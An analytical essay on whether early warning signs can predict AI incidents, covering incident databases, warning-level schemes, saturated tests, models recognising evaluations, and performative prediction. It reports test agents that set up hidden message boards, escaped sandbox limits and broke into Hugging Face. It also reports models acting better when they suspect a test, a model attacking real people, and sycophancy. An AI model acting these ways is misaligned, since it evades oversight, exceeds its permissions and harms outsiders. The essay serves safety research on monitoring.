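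AI incidents may not behave like fish populations. An agent's blocked attempt to delete a file may share a cause with a later successful one, so it can be more than a statistical coincidence. But investigators make the same mistake in selecting data if they search the logs only for the month before an incident. They will find oddities without knowing how many there were in other months.

Boettiger and Hastings recommend repeating experiments and keeping every run, including those that end well. AI developers can do this more easily than ecologists because they can run the same agents thousands of times and save every log.

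### What incident databases record

The best-known public record is the AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit reports. By 13 October 2025, it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). Abraham, Chen and colleagues warn that the number of recorded incidents can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists give it more attention.

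The database can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate for any precursor, because nobody reports a week in which an agent behaved oddly and no harm followed. It is also a poor place to look for precursors. Ezell and colleagues note that such databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning, which only the developer or the company using the agent may hold.

Abraham and colleagues tested how well the database tracks real events involving self-driving cars, for which better records exist. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the distance driven each year. The researchers compared 85 months of these records with the database's entries. The database had zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was only 0.12, and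 allowing for late reports did not raise it above 0.20.

They also sorted each month into one of six phases, from no known incidents to frequent, uncontrolled incidents. The phases based on the database matched those based on the state's records in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. Some disagreement was inevitable, because the database had no incidents in 46 months, while the state recorded collisions in every month. Even in the other 39 months, the phases matched only about 13 times.

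The number of incidents in the database was roughly flat while the cars drove more, so incidents per mile appeared to fall, although the decline could have been due to chance. For most AI products, the public has no measure of use equivalent to miles driven.

Other industries have reported incidents more completely. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Because so many collisions are reported and the number of flights is known, analysts can calculate how often collisions occur.

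### Three proposals for using weak signals

Abraham and colleagues suggest borrowing from public health, where officials often have to act on incomplete data. Analysts would adjust incident counts for late reports, media attention and the amount of use, and experts would then decide which of the six phases a type of harm had reached. Each phase would have its own measures, such as closer monitoring when incidents are rare and mandatory reports or audits when they increase rapidly.

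Tracking reported incidents can warn that a known kind of incident is becoming more common, but it can't warn of the first one. It may also be slow, since reports about self-driving cars entered the database an average of 170 days after the event. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), the corrected data showed a lasting change in March 2022, before the raw count surged in 2023. However, the researchers located that change using data that ran to September 2025, so it would not have provided a year's warning.

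The comparison with California's collision records tested the automated method on past data, and the method failed. Abraham and colleagues concluded that expert judgement was necessary. They showed that someone who knew the industry could use the same incident reports to pick out important changes in California, such as a second company's arrival in 2022 and its departure in 2023. But they did this after the events, and a fair test of expert judgement would need experts who didn't know what had happened next.

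In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a system based on "indications and warning", a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. They define an indicator as a type of behaviour that could signal a loss of human control, and an indication as evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Their seven indicators include deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources.

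Warning levels run from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviour has appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated cases in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 involves widespread cases, deliberate concealment, measurable harm, or at least three indicators in a single case. At level 5, people can no longer correct the system.

The lower levels could give early warning, but level 4 already includes harm, so it partly detects harm rather than warning of it. The paper reports that all seven indicators have appeared somewhere, so the presence of one no longer separates a dangerous month from an ordinary one. The useful measures are how often each indicator appears and how often harm follows. The paper's executive summary gives no lead time or false-alarm rate for any level and describes no test on past incidents.

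Gomez and colleagues address the later decision of when a government should involve other countries. They propose eight criteria that lead to one of three results: escalate, alert or discard. Some conditions, such as a developer's loss of control over its model, lead to escalation even if nobody has suffered harm. Small incidents with a common cause count together, and a near miss can produce an alert if it reveals a weakness that other systems share.

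The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents. The criteria called for escalation in five, an alert in two and no action in three. The researchers classed one of those last three, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, as a near miss. Because they chose only documented incidents and no quiet periods, the exercise shows which kinds of incident the criteria might overlook, but not how often the criteria would escalate something trivial.

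Gomez and colleagues also suggest monitoring harms that never stop completely by acting on abnormal changes in their rate, as banks do with fraud losses. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An alarm that went off whenever such users existed would never stop. Tracking the rate requires a record of ordinary weeks from the start, which would also provide the data for measuring false alarms.

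### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. Developers call this sycophancy. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that several changes, including one to make better use of user feedback, "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem when combined.

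Research from 2023 and 2024, which Ezell and colleagues cite, had given a general reason for concern by describing how users' feedback can reward agreeable answers over correct ones. But developers routinely train models on human feedback, so its use in an update would hardly have stood out.

Some expert testers provided a more specific sign. OpenAI acknowledged in a post on 2 May 2025 that they had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, and none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company released the update anyway, then began to withdraw it on 28 April.

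The testers' unease came early enough to be useful, because OpenAI could still have held the update back. Its reliability as a sign depends on how often testers feel the same about updates that turn out well. Suppose they have doubts about 20 of every 100 updates, including the two that go wrong. Only 10% of their warnings would be correct, although they would have caught both bad updates. A company might still decide that each warning justified a few more days of testing.

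### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they had found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server. OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products, so the incident provides little evidence of how often deployed agents do such things.

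The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Time before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents | 60 days |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent use the message board and notices forbidden internet access | About 6 weeks |
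| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they let the evaluation continue | 14 days |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes the server fail, and OpenAI opens a security incident | 6–7 days |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the server, which erases the messages, but agents create a new board | 3 days |
| 11 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | – |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts the investigation that uncovers the agents' activity | 8 days after |

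Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which they produced for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that within a few hours of the first message on the new message board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

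If an evaluator treats each agent as a separate case, joining the board had a positive predictive value of about 58% for joining the attack. But the agents influenced one another, so the data are closer to one event than to 1,200 separate ones. The 58% figure doesn't measure what share of such message boards lead to a break-in. The earlier board had existed for weeks without an attack on Hugging Face.

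Wijk and colleagues can't determine how clear the earlier signs were, because their investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July. The evidence for events in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI. The investigators spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report.

OpenAI also reviewed its training records and found that unauthorised communication between agents, and attempts to get around the limits of their environment, had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. These trends look like precursors, but nobody was watching them at the time, and OpenAI had improved its monitoring for these behaviours "using the hindsight of our investigation". A fair test would be to run the same monitor on training runs that did not precede an incident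 and count how often the rates rose there too.

### Ignored warnings or hindsight

One reading is that OpenAI had good precursors and failed to use them. Staff had seen the message board twice before the attack, and stopping the evaluation would have taken far less than the 14 days that remained after the June alert. Axios quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed or understand what the communication meant. On this view, the company needed better internal communication more than a better indicator.

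The signs may instead look clear only because everyone now knows what followed. AI systems often cheat on tasks, and most of their tricks are simple shortcuts. An agent's note about a missing file in May did not obviously foreshadow an attack on another company. Even one of the investigators later wrote an essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A commenter on the online edition of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, said they had not foreseen the details, although people had long predicted such behaviour in outline. Staff cannot tell from such a general prediction which evaluation to stop.

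The argument that the signs were clear only in hindsight is persuasive for May, when they were scattered and their meaning was unclear, but less persuasive for the period from 27 June to 5 July. By then agents had gained administrator access to the server, a security tool had raised an alert and the server had failed. A pause would also have been much less harmful than a break-in. If OpenAI had been willing to accept up to 99 unnecessary pauses to prevent one attack, an alert with a positive predictive value of just over 1% would have been enough to justify pausing.

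OpenAI's security team responded on 5 July by removing the agents' access and rebuilding the server, but the agents still had the same reasons to cheat when the evaluation resumed. By 8 July, they had a new message board. People can therefore notice an early, accurate precursor and still fail to prevent the incident if they misunderstand what caused the precursor.

The number of similar alerts that came to nothing is unknown. Some data for estimating it may already exist. METR had documented dozens of other incidents with agents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. To estimate a false-alarm rate, companies would also have to log the alerts that staff examined and dismissed, along with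 a sample of weeks without alerts.

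## Whether an indicator can lose accuracy as the event approaches

Some AI indicators could become less accurate as the event approaches, the opposite of what the hospital studies found. Measuring a patient's blood chemistry does not change it, but an AI model may behave differently in a test, and the developer may change plans because of the result. The most capable models are also the most likely to pass every test the developer has.

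### Tests that every model passes

A test is saturated when all the models under comparison score at or near the maximum. Suppose a developer gives five models 20 laboratory problems. Two of the models are dangerous, and both score 20. The three safe models score 4, 9 and 20. The test ranks four of the six dangerous–safe pairs correctly and ties on the other two, so the AUROC is 0.83. All four correctly ranked pairs include one of the two weakest models. Among the three models that scored 20, both dangerous–safe pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.50, which is no better than chance. The test can therefore distinguish dangerous models from safe models far below the dangerous level, but not from those just below it.

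Rule-out tests, which check for a skill that a dangerous model would need, are especially likely to lose accuracy as the event approaches. A model that fails probably isn't dangerous, but one that passes might be dangerous or might lack some other necessary skill. Once every new model passes, the test can't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, and its positive predictive value is no higher than the base rate.

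In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview reported this problem with a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic had estimated how long a person would need to reach certain scores on them.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | Below 5.3 = 40 hours |
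| Speeding up the training of a language model | 17× | 34× | 52× | 4× = 4–8 hours |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 = 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% = 40 hours |

Mythos Preview passed every threshold except the one for the compiler. Anthropic concluded that the tasks "no longer [provide] evidence that capabilities are short of the thresholds". The scores still separated the new model from its predecessors, so the tasks remained useful for ranking models. But even the ranking depended on the setup, because different supporting software raised Opus 4.6's result from 190× to 427×.

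Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, in all ten attempts. Anthropic no longer considers that test informative enough for its strongest models. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but was less confident in this judgment than for any earlier model.

Outside evaluators had similar trouble. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It would have needed more hard tasks to do so from testing alone.

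In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 called one result "inconclusive". A version of the model without the usual refusals had scored in the range Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation, but the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

Biology test results were a clearer warning, but not conclusive. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats scores above 0.80 as notable. It also scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions where experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and applied the safeguards for that threshold.

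Google has a formal category for doubts like those it first had about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model accordingly and adds safeguards. This is cautious, but the label covers both a model just below the level and one far above it.

These examples show that particular tests stopped being informative as models improved, but there are too few confirmed cases of models crossing a dangerous level to tell whether accuracy fell to chance near it.

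### Models that recognise tests

Fortune (2025) reported in October that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often showed evaluation awareness, meaning it recognised that it might be in a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, work covered in its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). In 96% of episodes in one test, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report about the work.

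The 96% measures how often the possibility came up, but not how often the model was convinced or whether it then acted differently. Measuring how well the model distinguishes tests from real work would also require the rate in real work. A model that suspected a test in 96% of tests and 95% of ordinary tasks could barely tell them apart.

Anthropic had also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models did. Anthropic said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). This greater uncertainty doesn't imply that the model behaves worse outside tests.

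Written suspicion may also understate the problem. Anthropic noted in June 2026 that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words, so the company also examines models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an AI judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means signs of awareness inside the model appear to be connected to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

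The 43% is lower than AISI's 96%, but it measures something more serious because it counts only cases where awareness influenced a choice. It doesn't show whether the choice became better or worse. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, faced a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence describing the environment as a behaviour benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

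Because the rest of the prompt stayed the same, the sentence probably caused the drop. But peralice chose the wording change that had looked most revealing in earlier work, spent only a couple of days on the experiment, and calls the results very tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested is also different from letting it work that out for itself.

The effect on a test result follows from a simple average:

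Measured rate = r × rate when the model recognises the test + (1 − r) × rate when it does not

Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 7% of the test runs it recognises as tests and 34% of the others. If it recognises 43% of tests, the measured rate will be 22%. If it recognises 96%, the measured rate will be 8%, although its behaviour in unrecognised situations has not changed. An evaluator who saw the rate fall from 22% to 8% between two models could easily mistake better recognition for better behaviour.

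AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's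 reasoning calls the situation a simulation. A test can therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk, and no standard correction will fix both errors.

This counts as accuracy falling near the event only if recognition increases as models become more dangerous. The rise from 32% to 43% is consistent with that, but it covers only four models, and the rates for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 were almost the same. Recognition also affects tests of behaviour more directly than tests of ability. It lowers an ability score only if the model deliberately underperforms, and Anthropic found no instances of that when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use.

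### Warnings that change the outcome

If a doctor treats a patient because of an alarm and the patient survives, an evaluator who looks only at the outcome will count the alarm as false. More effective treatment therefore makes the alarm appear less accurate.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die without treatment. An alarm goes off for 80 of those 100 and for 90 of the 900 who would survive anyway. Treatment saves 60 of the 80 if the alarm goes off early, but only 8 if it goes off late.

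| | Nobody responds | Early alarm | Late alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among flagged patients | 80 | 20 | 72 |
| Deaths among other patients | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Measured positive predictive value | 47% | 12% | 42% |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 50% | 78% |

The early and late alarms flag the same patients, so they predict equally well who would die untreated. But the late alarm appears far more accurate because it leaves less time to save anyone. The early alarm saves 60 lives and the late one saves eight.

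Unlike saturation and evaluation awareness, a successful response therefore makes indicators look more accurate near the event. This effect may explain part of the pattern in hospitals, where staff have more time to help patients whose deaths are further away. Dutta and colleagues hid the sepsis scores from staff, which prevented the scores from changing treatment. Staff could still recognise and treat sick patients, so hiding a score removes only part of the effect.

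A delayed or restricted AI release creates the same difficulty. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of its hacking abilities, and instead gave selected partners access for defensive work. If criminals never use the model in a major attack, the warning may have been mistaken, or the restriction may have worked.

Restricting a model can turn a correct warning into a false alarm only if the warning is about an attack, which the restriction may prevent. A warning about the model's abilities is unaffected, because restricting a model doesn't make it less capable. Pausing training, however, can turn a correct warning about abilities into a false alarm by delaying the dangerous ability.

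Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the general problem a mathematical form in *Performative Prediction*. Ordinary evaluation assumes that the data stay the same whichever model people use. In performative prediction, the data depend on the model:

Performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

Here θ is the prediction model, the loss measures its errors, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on the model's predictions. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the first model's use produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which measures each model's loss on the data that its own use produces.

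A single forecast illustrates the difference. Suppose 40% of a group of patients would die if staff expected no deaths, and a higher forecast leads staff to treat more of them:

Share who die = 40% − 0.75 × forecast

If the model predicts a 40% death rate, only 10% of patients die. If the developer retrains it on that result, it predicts 10%, staff treat fewer patients, and 32.5% die. With further retraining, the death rate is 15.6%, then 28.3%, and the model settles on a stable forecast of about 23%, where the prediction matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles in this way if changing the model changes the data little enough and the loss function meets certain conditions.

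The stable forecast of 23% has an average Brier score of 0.176, while a forecast of 31% has a better (lower) score of 0.160, even though only 17% of the patients die when the forecast is 31%. The exaggerated forecast scores better because it prompts more treatment, so more patients survive and outcomes are easier to predict. Rewarding forecasts for their accuracy after people have responded to them can therefore reward a misleading forecast.

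Sometimes no forecast can be right, because people's response to it changes the outcome. Suppose treatment lowers patients' risk of death from 40% to 10%, and staff treat everyone if the forecast risk is at least 20% and nobody if it is lower. Any forecast of 20% or more will then be too high, and any lower forecast will be too low. An "if-then" commitment to stop a release when the forecast risk exceeds a threshold creates a similar jump in the actual risk. The forecaster can avoid the problem by predicting what would happen if nobody responded, but the evaluator then needs some way to find out what would have happened.

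### Harder tests and evidence from real use

When a test is saturated, developers can replace it with one that still distinguishes between models. Mythos Preview had a perfect score on Cybench, but it scored 0.83 on CyberGym, a test based on flaws in real software, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6.

A replacement test can also be too hard. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of Google's newer hacking challenges from start to finish, and such challenges can't separate models that all fail. A useful test needs problems just below, at and just above the dangerous level, and those may be hard to find. Anthropic combines many benchmarks to estimate a model's overall ability, but most were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the estimate for that model less certain. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list harder hacking tests among their research priorities, along with evaluations that still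 work when a model can recognise them.

Some measures have no obvious maximum. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an exercise in which people used a model to plan difficult biology research. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days for those made with Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for those made with Opus 5.5. The measure still distinguished the two models, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has not explained what result would trigger its next threshold, and he doubts that the method will detect the crossing in advance.

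Evidence from real use can supplement tests. Anthropic's judgement about Mythos Preview relied mainly on its employees' experience with the model. In a survey of 18 of them, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its supporting software. These opinions are subjective, and first impressions can be wrong. Anthropic investigated early reports of major research contributions by the model and found that several had overstated them.

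Outside evaluators also now rely more on developers' information. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew mainly on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran a few tests of its own. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found that the model had improved substantially on tasks with checkable answers, relying mainly on one research task and information from Anthropic. This evidence may cover more than another saturated test would, but outsiders can't easily check it. It also arrives later, because employees must use a model before they can report on it.

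Evidence from real use may still get stronger near a threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company estimated that this less than doubled the overall pace of AI progress, because research also depends on computing power. Its threshold is a doubling. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated by November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. The two estimates used different methods, so they don't form a trend, but a direct measure of acceleration can't saturate as a fixed set of tasks can.

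### Measuring the change in accuracy

Developers could check whether a capability test gains or loses accuracy with distance by saving versions of each model during training and running the same tests on all of them. They would then measure how well the scores predict whether the model will reach the dangerous level within, say, a twofold or a fourfold increase in effective compute. The AUROC would be higher for the twofold increase if the tests followed the hospital pattern, but saturation would push it towards 0.5. Running old and new tests side by side would show whether replacing tests prevents this drop.

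The records would have to include models that never reached the level. Evaluators would also need evidence other than the tests to judge whether a model had reached it, to avoid something like label leakage. Versions of one model resemble each other, so a hundred of them would provide much less information than a hundred separately trained models.

To check whether evaluation awareness is making behaviour tests less accurate, evaluators can compare how often models misbehave on the same kinds of task in tests and in real use. If older models misbehaved equally often in both, but newer ones misbehaved much less often in tests, the tests would be losing accuracy as models advanced. A stable gap would still bias the results, but evaluators could allow for it.

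Acting on an alarm can change the outcome, which makes it harder to tell whether the alarm was justified. When the possible harm is small, a company can avoid this problem by recording alarms without acting on them. It can also do something doctors can't do with patients, which is to stop an AI agent's run, copy the saved state into an isolated system with no access to real data, and continue the run there many times. If the agent deletes the test database in 60 of 100 attempts, the alarm was probably justified even though the real database is intact. This estimate would be less reliable if the agent recognised that it was being tested.
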